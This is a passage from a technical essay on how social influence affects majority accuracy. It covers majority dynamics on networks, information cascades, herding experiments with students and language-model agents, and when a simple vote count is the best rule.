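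The match with the zero-temperature Ising model is exact if voters reconsider one at a time and everyone has an odd number of neighbours, as Tamuz and Tessler (2013) note in *Majority Dynamics and the Retention of Information*. A voter then switches only to agree with more neighbours, so each switch reduces the number of disagreeing pairs by at least one. The group therefore stops after at most one switch per link in the network. If everyone votes at once, the group may never stop. For example, two friends who disagree and each adopt the other's last vote will swap sides forever. Goles and Olivos proved in 1980 that a finite group voting this way either settles or alternates between two patterns.

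### Networks in which nobody is special

*Majority Dynamics and Aggregation of Information in Social Networks* (Mossel, Neeman and Tamuz, 2012) divides voters into social types. Two voters have the same type if they occupy equivalent positions, so that nobody could tell them apart on a drawing of the network without names. On a ring everyone has the same type, while in a group with one leader, the leader is the only voter of their type.

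Their theorem concerns the size m of the smallest type. If each signal is right with probability s, write δ for 2s − 1, the expected lead as a share of the votes. The chance of a wrong majority is then at most

C × m^(−Cδ/ln(1/δ))

where C is a positive constant that does not depend on the network. Majority accuracy therefore tends to 1 as the smallest type grows, however many rounds of voting take place. The theorem also covers voters who give some friends more weight than others, and elections in stages, provided that the rules treat both answers alike and an extra vote for an answer never hurts it. Since nobody has worked out a useful value of C, the theorem gives no accuracy for a group of a particular size.

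The proof follows majority accuracy as s rises from one half. At one half the starting votes contain no evidence, so the majority is right half the time. The slope of accuracy against s is the sum, over all voters, of the chance that changing that voter's starting vote would change the final result. If one voter has a large chance of this, so do the other voters of that type, and m such chances add up to a steep slope. If no voter has a large chance, a theorem by Michel Talagrand shows that the slope is still at least a constant multiple of ln(m) times the remaining chance of error. In both cases, majority accuracy rises quickly towards 1.

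Mossel and colleagues also prove that, for any s above one half, no voter's accuracy ever falls below s under such rules. Following the neighbours can still make the majority less accurate, even though no individual voter becomes less accurate.

A ring shows both effects. Let each voter count their own vote along with those of the two neighbours. Two adjacent voters who agree never change again, because they already form a majority of two out of three. Only voters in alternating stretches switch, and each joins the nearer block. Individual accuracy ends at

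(2s² − s³) / (1 − s + s²)

which is 66% for signals that are right 60% of the time. But the votes now come in blocks, and on a ring of 101 voters they count as only about 31 independent ones. Majority accuracy slips from 98% to about 97%.

### Five leaders

Now suppose that five leaders keep their starting votes and everyone else votes with the majority of the leaders. If each leader is right with probability 0.6, the chances that three, four or five are right are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078. The majority is therefore right 68% of the time however large the group is, as in the earlier case of five committed voters. Individual accuracy rises from 60% to 68%, while majority accuracy in a large group falls from nearly 100% to 68%. Eleven leaders would raise both figures to 75%.

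The outcome changes if the leaders listen to their followers. Suppose everyone votes at the same time, most leaders start out wrong and most followers start out right. In the first round, the followers adopt the leaders' wrong answer and the leaders adopt the followers' right one. They swap back in the second round and keep swapping after that. An election after an odd number of rounds has a 68% chance of being right, and one after an even number is right almost every time.

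Mossel and colleagues construct a network in which a wrong majority can last even though all influence is mutual. Each voter's starting signal is right two times in three. Everyone sees three leaders, and the other voters form any number of separate circles of four, whose members all see one another. Each voter also counts their own vote, so a circle member counts seven votes. If all three leaders start out wrong, a single wrong member in a circle makes four wrong votes out of seven, and the whole circle votes wrong in the first round. About 80% of circles contain such a member. The leaders switch to the right answer in the same round, because most starting votes were right. But each of those circles now has four wrong votes of its own against the leaders' three, so it stays wrong, and in the next round the leaders follow the wrong majority. The three leaders all start out wrong one time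 in 27, so majority accuracy approaches 96% instead of 100% as the number of circles grows.

Some failures of this kind are negligible in practice. Eli Berger built arbitrarily large networks in which 18 voters win everyone over whenever all 18 start out agreeing. Majority accuracy therefore cannot tend to 1 as these networks grow, but with signals that are right 60% of the time, all 18 start out wrong only about once in 15 million votes.

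In Berger's networks, some people must have more and more neighbours as the group grows. If everyone has at most d neighbours and the number of rounds is fixed, majority accuracy tends to 1 as the group grows. A vote after t rounds depends only on starting votes within t steps, so each vote is correlated with a limited number of others, and the average covariance tends to 0. The expected share of right votes is still at least s, so Pivato's result applies. The argument fails when the number of rounds grows with the group, because distant votes can then become correlated. Tamuz and Tessler conjecture that, on any large network with a limit on the number of neighbours, the best method of reading the votes would recover the truth even after the voting has settled. They prove it for networks such as grids, where the number of people within a given distance grows slowly, if the signals are accurate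 enough.

### When a lead becomes unanimity

An expander is a network with no poorly connected parts. If everyone in an expander has d neighbours, the number of links between any two sets of voters is close to what it would be if the links were random. How far the number can deviate depends on λ, the second-largest eigenvalue (ignoring signs) of the table that records who is linked to whom. A small λ/d means the network is well connected.

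Mossel and colleagues prove that every voter ends up with the leading answer if λ/d is at most 3/16 and the lead is at least 4λ/d of all voters. Anyone who is wrong after a round had mostly wrong neighbours before it. If wrong voters are in the minority, an expander has too few links to them for many voters to have mostly wrong neighbours, so at most one voter in eight is wrong after the first round. By the same argument, the wrong side stays small in later rounds. If some voters never settled on the leading answer, they would be too few to have most of their links among themselves. At least one of them would then have a majority of settled neighbours and would have to join them, so no such voters can remain.

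If everyone in a random network has 1,001 neighbours, λ is about 63. The theorem then requires about 63% of the starting votes to be right, but the wrong voters can be anywhere in the network.

Unanimity can fail on sparser networks. *Resolution of a conjecture on majority dynamics* (2019) cites a proof that random networks in which everyone has four neighbours do not become unanimous, even from a clear starting lead. Wrong voters who form a ring each have two wrong neighbours out of four, so they never change if tied voters keep their votes. Damron and Sen (2019) report in *Zero-temperature Glauber dynamics on the 3-regular tree and the median process* that a slight lead also fails to produce unanimity on an infinite tree in which everyone has three neighbours. A majority can still be right without unanimity, as in the earlier example of the ring of 101 voters.

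On well-connected networks, a lead survives a little randomness in the voters' responses. Li and Sly (2026), in *Improved rapid phase ordering for Ising dynamics on random regular graphs*, study Glauber voters with no field. If d is large and the coupling J is at least a constant divided by d, a starting lead of a small fixed share of the votes settles within about ln(n) rounds into a majority that lasts exponentially long, as in a fully mixed group above the critical point. Earlier proofs for large d needed a coupling of about ln(d)/d.

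### A lead of two votes

Much smaller leads are enough when the links are random and each voter sees a large part of the group. In *Reaching a Consensus on Random Networks* (2019), Tran and Vu link each pair of voters with probability one half. They prove that if one side starts six votes above half in a group of at least 550, it wins everyone over within four rounds with probability at least 93%. In 10,000 simulations with 5,001 voters against 4,999, the larger side won 94% of the time, usually in three rounds.

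Sah and Sawhney (2021), in *Majority Dynamics*, showed that when half of all pairs are linked, the probability that a side with a lead of Δ votes wins approaches Φ(Δ√(2/π)) as the group grows. The side ahead after the first round almost always wins. In that round, each of the n voters sees a random half of the group, and a lead of Δ votes makes each voter more likely to join the leading side by about Δ/√(2πn). Over all n voters, this adds up to an expected new lead of Δ√(2n/π), while chance moves the new lead by about √n in either direction. With 10,000 voters, a lead of two votes becomes one of about 160, give or take 100.

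The last column below gives the chance that the leading side is right, if each signal is right 51% of the time and both answers were equally likely beforehand.

| Starting lead in votes | Chance that the leading side wins everyone | Chance that the leading side is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 51% |
| 2 | 94% | 52% |
| 3 | 99% | 53% |

On this network, a small initial lead grows until everyone agrees, even though such a lead is very weak evidence of which answer is correct. But majority accuracy barely falls, because the final result differs from the first count only when that count was nearly tied, and a nearly tied count is hardly more accurate than a coin toss. For 1,001 voters with these signals, majority accuracy stays at about 74%.

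On sparser random networks, a lead grows more slowly, by a factor of roughly √D per round, where D is the average number of neighbours. If a million voters start by tossing coins, one side typically leads by about 1,000 votes. With 100 neighbours each, this lead grows to about 10,000 after one round and 100,000 after two, and is comparable to the size of the whole group after about three.

Itai Benjamini and colleagues conjectured that coin-toss starts lead to near-unanimity whenever D grows without limit, however slowly. The first proofs needed D to be at least about √n, or 1,000 neighbours in a group of a million (ignoring constants). *A new bound in Majority Dynamics on Random Graphs* (Jaffe, 2025) reduced this to n^(1/3), or 100 neighbours, and *A new density limit for unanimity in majority dynamics on random graphs* (Kim and Tran, 2025) came within a logarithmic factor of the same value.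 These proofs follow the random links for two or three rounds, too few for a lead to grow large on a sparser network. *Majority dynamics on sparse random graphs* (Goel and Sah, 2026) tracks each voter's full voting history for as many rounds as necessary. It gives a computer-checked proof of full unanimity whenever D is at least n^ε, for any fixed ε above zero. The conjecture remains open only for networks in which D grows more slowly than every power of n.

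The majority's initial lead is much larger when voters have evidence than when they toss coins. Tran and Vu's follow-up, *The "Power of Few" Phenomenon* (2023), implies that if signals are right 60% of the time, an average of slightly more than 100 neighbours is enough for a large random network of n voters to become unanimously right with near certainty. The average must also exceed ln(n), because below that level some voters have no neighbours and never change their votes.

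Random links matter for this result. *Majority Dynamics on Assortative Sparse Stochastic Block Models* (Dumitriu, Juo and Wang, 2026) studies two camps whose members have more links within their own camp than with the other. Everyone still ends up with the larger camp's opinion if its lead is large enough. This takes at most three rounds if members of the smaller camp see about as many opponents as allies. If they see clearly more allies, the number of rounds grows as a power of the size of the group, so an error in a close-knit minority can last a very long time.

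### Rumours down a tree

Everyone so far had a private signal, but when a rumour spreads, only its source may have any evidence. Suppose the source tells b followers, each of them tells b more, and so on, and each person reverses the message with probability e. Mossel's *Survey* explains that this is the Ising model on a tree with no field and coupling J, where tanh(J) = 1 − 2e.

Suppose the source is right, and count each right vote as +1 and each wrong vote as −1. Each step multiplies the expected vote by 1 − 2e. Generation g has b^g members, so its expected margin is

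(b(1 − 2e))^g

If the votes were independent, chance would move the margin by about √(b^g). The expected margin outgrows this if

b(1 − 2e)² > 1

People who heard the rumour through the same person also share that person's errors, which adds variation to the margin. When the condition holds, this extra variation grows only as fast as the expected margin, so the majority of the last generation stays more accurate than a coin toss however long the rumour travels. When the condition fails, the expected margin shrinks relative to the random variation, and the majority's accuracy tends to one half. *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* (2022) traces the condition to 1966 work by Harry Kesten and Bernt Stigum.

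With three followers per person, the error rate must be below about 21% for the network to preserve a correct majority. Generation ten has 59,049 members. At an error rate of 25%, each member is right 50.05% of the time and their majority about 56% of the time, but by generation twenty the majority is right only about 51% of the time. At an error rate of 10%, each member of generation ten is right 55% of the time and their majority at least 72% of the time. At that rate, the majority cannot be right more than 97% of the time, because all the last generation's information came through the source's first three followers.

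This threshold is stricter than the critical point. *Rapid phase ordering for Ising and Potts dynamics on random regular graphs* (2025) gives the critical coupling for random networks with d neighbours each as tanh(J) = 1/(d − 1). With four neighbours, this corresponds to an error rate of one third. At an error rate of one quarter, the coupling is therefore strong enough to sustain an existing majority on such a network, but too weak to carry one source's message down a long tree.

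Once the error rate is too high for a simple count of the last generation's votes to work, no other way of reading those votes works either. Counting in stages fails at a lower error rate. This method works back towards the source by replacing each group of three followers with their majority, then doing the same with the results, and so on. Mossel reports that it works only for error rates below 1/6 (about 17%). Between 1/6 and 21%, a direct count of a distant generation still contains information about the source, while the staged count ends up no better than a coin toss.

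### Acting only on a consensus

A group that gets stuck between two answers can treat the deadlock as a warning. In *The wisdom of stalemates*, Winklmayr, Kao and colleagues (2020) simulated groups of 3 to 200 animals choosing between two options, such as places to feed. Each animal had about five neighbours, most of them close by. The animals took turns adopting the majority view of their neighbours, and the group acted only if everyone ended up agreeing. Accuracy was the share of right decisions among the trials that reached a consensus.

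By this measure, consensus was more accurate than a plain majority of the starting votes. Groups with nearly even starting votes were the most likely to have a wrong majority, and they rarely reached consensus. Large groups, few neighbours and tight clusters made stalemates more common and the remaining decisions more accurate. Networks with hubs nearly always reached consensus and gained little accuracy.

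The gain was largest when some animals relied on a shared cue, such as a loud noise. Suppose 30% follow a shared cue that is right 55% of the time, and the rest have independent signals that are right 60% of the time. About 72% of the starting votes are right when the cue is right, but only 42% when it is wrong. A plain majority in a large group is therefore right just 55% of the time, less than the 58.5% accuracy of a single member. But a correct majority of 72% is much more likely to become a consensus than a wrong majority of 58%, so most of the decisions that the group does reach are right.

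The comparison favours consensus, because the plain majority had to decide every time. A plain count could also abstain when the result is close, though animals have nobody to count their votes. With 51 independent signals that are each right 55% of the time, a majority is right about 76% of the time, but one that wins by at least 11 votes is right at least 90% of the time. When signals are independent and equally good, no local procedure that decides equally often can be more accurate than such a rule, because the margin contains all the available evidence.

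Whether a group should abstain depends on how much harm a stalemate does. With independent signals, even a narrow majority is more likely to be right than wrong, so abstaining is worthwhile only if an error would do more harm than a right decision would do good, or if the group can collect new evidence and try again. In most of the simulated cases, two or fewer fresh starts were enough to reach a consensus. With a strong shared cue, a modest majority can be more likely wrong than right, and abstaining is then better even if an error would do no more harm than a right decision would do good. A school of fish under attack may have no time to collect new evidence or try again. Winklmayr and colleagues found that the networks of real schools became denser after an alarm. In their model, this made consensus more likely but less accurate.

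## What happens when people vote in turn and see earlier votes?

In a roll-call vote, or on a website that displays a running tally, people vote once and in order. Each person can see the earlier votes but not the evidence behind them. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, proved that sensible people may then follow earlier voters instead of their own evidence, and that the group does worse than it could. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described the same effect that year and called it an informational cascade.

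### Information cascades

Suppose every voter has a private signal that is right with probability q, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains what happens with three voters. Ann votes first and follows her signal. Bob votes second and can infer Ann's signal from her vote. If his own signal agrees with hers, he votes as she did. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out, and we assume he follows his own. Either way, his vote reveals his signal.

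Carol votes third. If Ann and Bob voted differently, their signals cancel out and Carol follows her own. If they voted alike, she has two signals on one side and at most one on the other, so she joins them whatever her own signal is. The fourth voter then learns nothing from her vote and is in the same position she was, so the fourth voter also joins them, as does everyone later in the queue.

A voter is in an information cascade when the best choice no longer depends on the voter's own signal. Here a cascade starts as soon as the two voters in a pair agree, counting the pairs from the front of the queue. Hino, Irie and colleagues show in *Detection of phase transition in generalized Pólya urn in information cascade experiment* (2015) that it favours the true answer with probability

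q² / (q² + (1 − q)²)

which is 0.69 for signals that are right 60% of the time. On average, fewer than four people vote on their own signals before the cascade starts. Everyone later in the queue is right 69% of the time instead of 60%, so each of them gains by ignoring their own signal. But the majority of 101 voters is also right only 69% of the time, compared with 98% if they had voted without seeing one another. Hiding the tally from the first 25 voters would raise this to about 86%, because later voters would then see 25 votes that all reflect private signals.

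A cascade is also fragile, because it rests on a surplus of two signals however many people have joined it. If someone publishes opposing evidence as strong as one private signal, the next voter's own signal matters again. By contrast, a wrong majority in an Ising group above the critical point becomes harder to dislodge as the group grows. The models differ because voters in the cascade model know that most earlier votes were imitation and discount them.

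### Herders and independents

Real voters may not be so careful, and some have no evidence at all. Masato Hisakado and Shintaro Mori model a queue of two kinds of voters in random order. A share p are herders, who have no signal and base their votes on the earlier ones. (In this section p means the share of herders, not individual accuracy.) The rest are independents, who ignore the earlier votes and are right with probability q, which is above one half.

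Suppose first that everyone can see the full tally, and let z be the share of right votes so far. The next voter is right with probability

(1 − p)q + p × g(z)

where g(z) is the chance that a herder votes for the true answer. If this probability is above z, the share of right votes tends to rise, and if it is below z, the share tends to fall. The long-run result therefore depends on the shape of g.

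The simplest herders always vote for the side that is ahead and toss a coin if there is a tie. If the right answer is ahead, all of them vote for it, and the share of right votes moves towards p + (1 − p)q. If the wrong answer is ahead, only independents vote for the right one, and the share moves towards (1 − p)q. A wrong majority can sustain itself if this second value is below one half, which happens when

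p > 1 − 1/(2q)

Below this threshold, independents who vote correctly make up more than half of all new voters, so they eventually overturn any wrong majority by themselves. The threshold is 1/6 for q = 0.6, and only 1/2 even if independents are always right.

We can calculate how often such a group ends up wrong. With q = 0.6 and p = 0.5, a new vote is right with probability 0.8 when the right answer is ahead, 0.3 when it is behind and 0.55 when there is a tie. A lead of one vote for the right answer ever disappears with probability 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, and a lead of one vote for the wrong answer with probability 0.3/0.7 = 3/7. If β is the chance that a tied group ends up with a lasting right majority, then

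β = 0.55 × (3/4 + β/4) + 0.45 × (3/7)β

which gives β = 0.62. Majority accuracy is therefore 62% even in a very large group, hardly better than asking one independent. Yet half of the votes come from independents, and a count of their votes alone would almost always be right. Errors also become permanent early on. Once the right answer is ten votes behind, it has about one chance in 5,000 of ever drawing level.

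Other herders copy in proportion to the votes they see, so a herder who sees 70% of votes for one answer chooses it with probability 0.7. The share of correct votes, z, then settles where z = (1 − p)q + pz, whose only solution is z = q. These herders do not change individual accuracy in the long run, and a large enough group always ends up with a correct majority. The copying group with five committed voters did worse because its evidence came from a fixed number of people, whereas here new independent voters keep adding evidence.

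But proportional copying can make z approach q very slowly. Without herders, the number of votes must grow fourfold to halve the typical distance between them. *Two kinds of Phase transitions in a Voting model* (Hisakado and Mori, 2012) implies that with 90% herders it must grow about a thousandfold.

The third type of herder follows an S-curve and is right with probability

g(z) = ½ (1 + tanh(λ(z − ½)))

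where λ sets the steepness. With λ = 3.8, a herder who sees a 75% majority joins it 87% of the time. The table compares the three types when q = 0.6, half of the voters are herders and everyone sees the full tally.

| How herders respond to the tally | Share of right votes in the long run | Majority accuracy in a very large group |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 80% or 30% | 62% |
| Copy in proportion | 60% | close to 100% |
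| S-curve with λ = 3.8 | 72% | close to 100% |

Herders who follow this S-curve improve the average vote without making an error permanent. If the curve were steeper or the share of herders larger, the vote could again settle on the second, wrong outcome.

### Why S-curve herders are an Ising model

Suppose a herder sees r votes, and let S be the number of right votes minus the number of wrong ones. Then z − ½ equals S/(2r), and the S-curve is Glauber's formula with coupling J = λ/(2r) and no field.

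In *Information cascade, Kirman's ant colony model, and kinetic Ising model* (2014), Hisakado and Mori show that voting in turn matches the Ising model exactly if everyone is an S-curve herder who sees only the last r votes. The latest r + 1 votes correspond to the spins of a fully mixed group. The next voter sees all of them except the oldest, which the new vote replaces. Under Glauber dynamics, a voter's new vote does not depend on their old one, so it does not matter whether the oldest voter votes again or a newcomer takes over. The votes therefore behave like those of an Ising group of r + 1 members who reconsider in a fixed order instead of a random one. Each step still leaves the Boltzmann distribution unchanged. Physicists call an Ising model with such an updating rule a kinetic Ising model.

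Independents act like a field. If everyone sees the full tally, the average vote of the herders, v, satisfies the mean-field equation

v = tanh(Kv + h)

with K = pλ/2 and h = λ(1 − p)(2q − 1)/2. As Hisakado and Mori point out, the outcome can still differ from that of an Ising model in equilibrium, where a field leaves only the right majority. Members of an Ising group can switch, so a wrong majority eventually collapses. In a queue with a full tally, nobody switches and each new vote changes the shares less than the one before, so the error can last forever.

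The S-curve can also arise when a herder mistakenly treats every earlier vote as an independent signal of known accuracy. If the herder uses Bayes' theorem to work out how likely each answer is, and votes for each answer with that probability, the votes follow the S-curve exactly, with a fixed J. Since λ = 2rJ, the curve becomes steeper as the tally grows. After many votes, the herder is practically certain to follow the majority, although much of that majority may consist of other herders.

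### Showing only the latest votes

A wrong majority can last only if herders take many earlier votes into account. Suppose herders follow the majority of only the last r votes, where r is odd to prevent ties. If r is 5, a wrong majority among those votes disappears once enough independents in a row happen to vote correctly. A run of wrong votes by independents can also overturn a correct majority, but this happens less often because independents are right more often than wrong. The group therefore switches back and forth, but its majority is correct more often than wrong.

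Hisakado and Mori estimate the rates of these switches from the chance that independents alone supply a majority of the r votes. With q = 0.6 and p = 0.5, 30% of all voters are independents who vote correctly, and the chance that they make up at least three of five voters is 16%. The chance for independents who vote wrongly is 6%, so switches towards the truth are nearly three times as likely as switches away from it. If herders see the last 51 votes, this ratio rises to more than a thousand, but switches in both directions are much rarer.

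When voters see only the last r votes and choose each option with probability proportional to its share of them, the number of right votes among the last r also keeps changing. This number follows the beta-binomial distribution, as in a group with committed voters.

The earlier paper *Digital herders and phase transition in a voting model* used a mean-field approximation to argue that a wrong majority could last whenever herders see at least three votes. The 2014 paper withdraws this claim. The approximation ignores the chance runs of votes that let a group with limited memory escape a wrong majority.

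The simulations for q = 0.6 and p = 0.5 show that seeing more earlier votes has both benefits and drawbacks. The share of right votes cannot exceed 0.8 in the long run, because the independents are right only 60% of the time even when every herder is right.

| Earlier votes that herders see | Average share of right votes |
|---|---|
| All | About 0.6, with almost no change after the first 100 votes |
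| Last 5 | About 0.65, after 200 votes |
| Last 51 | About 0.8, after 100,000 votes |

These averages understate how much a short view improves the majority's accuracy. When voters see the full tally, 0.6 is an average over groups stuck at 0.8 and groups stuck at 0.3. When they see only five votes, every group eventually has about 65% right votes, because right and wrong periods average out. A count of all the votes is then almost certain to be right if the queue is long enough, but a count of only the last five would be wrong about 30% of the time.

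Seeing more earlier votes makes each vote more accurate in the end, but a group that starts on the wrong side may stay there for a very long time, because the average wait for a switch grows exponentially with r. Hisakado and Mori propose increasing r slowly. In one simulation, r was three times the natural logarithm of the number of votes so far, so herders saw about 14 votes after the first 100, 28 after 10,000 and 41 after a million. The share of right votes rose smoothly to 0.8, and until about 100,000 votes it was higher than when herders always saw 51 votes.

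This works because a short view at the start lets the group correct early errors quickly, and a longer view later keeps it on the right side. Metalworkers anneal metal in a similar way, cooling it slowly so that its atoms have time to settle into a good arrangement. Showing the full tally from the beginning is like cooling the metal suddenly. The view has to widen very slowly. If it grows in proportion to the number of votes, the group can again get stuck on the wrong side.

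### Quizzes with students

In *Phase transition to two-peaks phase in an information cascade voting experiment*, Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi (2011) studied how people respond to a tally of earlier answers by giving students quiz questions with two possible answers. In 2010, two groups of 31 students at Kitasato University answered 100 questions. In 2011, two groups of 52 at Hokkaido University answered 120, such as whether a mosquito or a honeybee beats its wings faster. The students took turns. Each answered every question first without help, then after seeing a tally of the last few students' answers, and finally after seeing a tally of all earlier answers.

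One student learned that 22 of the previous 31 had named Beethoven as the composer of the "Pathétique" symphony, and only nine had named Tchaikovsky, the right answer.

In the 2011 experiment, the share of right answers did have two peaks when students could see the full tally. The experiment produced 240 sequences of answers, one for each question in each group. When students answered alone, between 35% and 65% of the answers were right in 125 sequences. When they could see the full tally, this was true of only 27 sequences, while fewer than 35% of the answers were right in 62 and more than 75% were right in 137.

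The lower peak does not consist only of groups that were unlucky at the start, as the following comparison makes clear.

| Share who were right when answering alone | Number of sequences | Wrong majority with the full tally |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | 60 | 49 |
| 45% to 55% | 43 | 16 |
| 55% to 65% | 46 | 9 |
| 65% to 75% | 45 | 2 |
| Above 75% | 46 | 0 |

Of the 76 wrong majorities, 49 were on questions that most students had already got wrong when answering alone, and there the tally amplified an existing error. The clearest evidence that chance decided the outcome comes from the 43 sequences in which students were about evenly split beforehand. Of these, 16 ended with a wrong majority. Over all 240 sequences, individual accuracy rose from about 58% to 66%, but the majority was still wrong almost a third of the time.

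Mori and colleagues then estimated how herders respond to the tally. They assumed that students who know the answer are always right and that the others guess when they are alone. If 60% of the answers to a question are right, for example, 20% of the students know the answer and 80% are herders. After subtracting the votes of those who know, they fitted this curve to the herders' choices:

chance of choosing an answer = ½ (1 + 0.761 × tanh(3.80(z − ½)))

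where z is now the share of earlier students who chose that answer. A herder who sees a 60% majority joins it 64% of the time, and one who sees a 75% majority joins it 78% of the time. Even if everyone so far has given the same answer, the herder goes along with it only 86% of the time. The response is steeper than proportional copying when the tally is close, but much less steep than following the majority outright. *Digital herders and phase transition in a voting model* had concluded from a first experiment with 31 students that nearly all herders simply follow the majority, which the fitted curve contradicts.

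A simulation with this curve reproduced the results for groups of about 50. In simulations with up to a million voters, a wrong majority could last only if more than 93.4% of the voters were herders. If herders always followed the majority and those who know the answer were always right, the threshold would be 50%, so people's milder response to the majority makes a lasting error much less likely. But a group of 50 is too small to benefit fully, and in the experiment wrong majorities were common even when the share of herders was well below 93.4%.

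Mori and colleagues acknowledge that their groups were too small to establish the threshold directly, and that the evidence for it depends on the simulation. The design may also have weakened the students' response to the tally, because every student had already answered the same question alone and some may have been reluctant to change their answer.

### When everyone has some evidence

Students who guess at a quiz question have no private signal, unlike voters in the theory of cascades. Hino and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which all 307 students had one. A computer chose one of two urns with different mixtures of red and blue balls, and the students guessed which one. Each saw the colour of one ball from the chosen urn and a tally of earlier guesses. The signal was right with probability 5/9, 6/9, 7/9 or 8/9, depending on the mixtures. About 50 to 63 students guessed in turn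 on each question, and there were 200 questions for each of the three weaker signals and 400 for the strongest.

The average share of right guesses was close to what the cascade formula predicts, but the students did not behave as the theory assumes. Their guesses correlated more strongly with the tally (about 0.6) than with their own signals (about 0.3), but they still gave their signals some weight. Later guesses could therefore overturn a wrong majority if the signals were strong enough.

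Hino and colleagues plotted the chance of a right guess against the share of earlier guesses that were right, and used this curve to simulate up to a million guesses. For the weakest signals, a group could settle on either answer. For signals with an accuracy of 7/9 or 8/9, only a right majority could last. At 6/9 the data were too uncertain to tell. Correction could be extremely slow, and at 7/9 some simulated groups still had a wrong majority after a million guesses. These conclusions are extrapolated from sequences of about 60 people, and a small error in the curve could change the number of lasting outcomes.

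### Language models choosing in turn

In October 2026, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues reported a similar experiment in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They tested 13 language models, among them GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small models. Each run used 720 copies of one model, with different invented personalities. Each copy saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In 16 runs per model, each copy could also see how often earlier copies had recommended each song. Eight of these runs listed the songs in random order, and eight put the most recommended songs at the top. A separate run of 1,440 copies without any counts measured how popular each song was on its own merits.

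Visible counts changed the recommendations of all 13 models. The choices of the first 30 copies predicted a song's later success better than its independent popularity did. This was true for 12 of the 13 models when songs were in random order and for all 13 when they were sorted. Models that reason in writing before answering strayed less from their independent choices than the others did.

Hashemi and colleagues compared these results with a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. On a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the models' choices differed from their independent choices by about nine times as much as people's did, on average, when the songs were in random order, and by four times as much when they were sorted. People's choices moved back towards independent popularity in the second half of 15 out of 16 runs, while the models' choices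 showed no consistent correction. The comparison is rough, since people listened to the songs and chose which to download, whereas the models read lyrics and made recommendations. Because there was no right answer, the experiment measured herding but not its effect on majority accuracy.

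## Is a simple count still the best rule when voters influence each other?

So far, the side with more than half of the votes has always won. Suppose instead that an official collects the votes, knows who listens to whom, and may use any rule to choose the answer. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the official is wrong least often when choosing the answer that makes the observed votes more probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood.

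Such a rule can beat a simple count. In the last row of the first section's table, the majority is usually wrong, but it is wrong only when the vote is 51 to 50, and it is always wrong then. An official who knew this could side with the minority after every 51 to 50 vote, and with the majority otherwise, and never be wrong. That pattern is contrived, and social influence may or may not produce anything like it.

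### When the network cancels out

Conitzer (2012), in *Should social network structure be taken into account in elections?*, argues that the official should ignore the network: "one person, one vote". The argument assumes that the probability of the votes splits into two factors:

P(votes | answer) = G(votes, answer) × N(votes)

G contains one term for each voter, which describes how strongly that voter tends towards the true answer. N describes how neighbours affect one another. It can be as complicated as the network, but it must be the same whichever answer is true. The official compares the two answers by dividing one probability by the other, so N cancels out. If all voters have the same term in G, the comparison depends only on the count of the votes.

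An Ising electorate in which everyone has the same field meets this condition. The field supplies G, and the coupling terms supply N, since they depend on whether neighbours agree and not on who is right. The constant Z is also the same for both answers, because reversing every vote turns one case into the other. If the winning side leads by M votes, the odds that it is right are therefore the same on any network as in a fully mixed group:

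exp(2hM)

A hub's vote counts for as much as anyone else's.

A simple count can still be the best rule even though neighbours who agree could just be repeating each other. Suppose two voters would each be right 60% of the time alone, so that h = 0.203. If they agree, the odds that they are right are exp(4h), or 2.25 to 1, the same as for two independent voters. Stronger coupling makes them agree more often, but each keeps receiving new evidence, which makes it harder for them to stay wrong together than to stay right together.

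If some voters have better evidence than others, each vote should have weight in proportion to that voter's own field. A voter with no evidence should have zero weight, even if well-informed friends make that voter right 80% of the time, because the vote adds no information beyond what is in the friends' votes.

### The right answer with the wrong confidence

In the earlier example with h = 0.02 and K = 0.75, each of the 1,001 voters is right 54% of the time after they influence one another. A vote of 541 to 460 has a margin of 81, which is about average for this group. With that margin, the odds that the majority is right are exp(2 × 0.02 × 81), or about 26 to 1, a probability of 96%.

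An official who treats the voters as independent and 54% accurate will choose the same answer but calculate odds of (0.54/0.46)^81, which is more than 400,000 to 1, or a probability of over 99.999%. To calculate the right confidence, the official needs the accuracy that voters would have without influence, which is 51%.

Even the 96% figure depends on the noise being redrawn. If each voter instead has a fixed signal, influence at K = 0.75 roughly quadruples the lead in the first count, so a final lead of 81 votes reflects a first-count lead of only about 20.

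| How the 541 to 460 result arose | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Independent voters, each right 54% of the time | over 99.999% |
| K = 0.75, noise redrawn at each vote | 96% |
| K = 0.75, signals fixed | about 69% |

The majority's answer is the best choice in every row, so an official who only has to choose an answer can ignore the differences between rows. They matter if the official must also decide whether to act on the result or collect more evidence.

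The formula exp(2hM) also requires the group to have reached equilibrium. With K = 2, the 1,001 voters soon settle on a margin of about 960 votes. The formula would then give odds of more than a quadrillion to one that the majority is right, but the majority they first settle on is right only 81% of the time.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this kind of overconfidence in language models that judge other models' answers. They prompted each of five models in two ways to make a panel of ten judges, which compared pairs of answers. On one category of questions, the judges' preference for the better answers was statistically significant in 79% of samples of 100 pairs when the test treated every vote as independent, but in 52% when it treated each pair as a single observation. In one sample, the same 1,000 votes were 2.03 standard errors from an even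 split by the first test and 1.52 by the second. The usual threshold is 1.96, so only the first result was significant. In two other categories, the tests disagreed at most 2% of the time.

### When the evidence comes from conversations

Conitzer's first argument does not cover every kind of influence. A year later, *The Maximum Likelihood Approach to Voting on Social Networks* (Conitzer, 2013) proposed a model in which the network does matter. Each pair of neighbours has one conversation, which favours the true answer with probability p, independently of all other conversations. Everyone has an odd number of neighbours and votes for the side that won most of their conversations. The official sees the votes but not how the conversations went.

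Here two votes can come from one piece of evidence. Suppose that four pairs of friends talk only within their pair, and all eight people vote for answer A. Six other people vote for B. One of them has talked to each of the other five, who have talked to nobody else. A wins the count by 8 to 6, but only four conversations favored A, while five favored B. The official should therefore choose B, which is right with probability p.

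When the two friends agree, their votes contain less evidence than those of two agreeing voters in the Ising model. With p = 0.6, the odds that the friends are right are 1.5 to 1, compared with 2.25 to 1 for the Ising voters.

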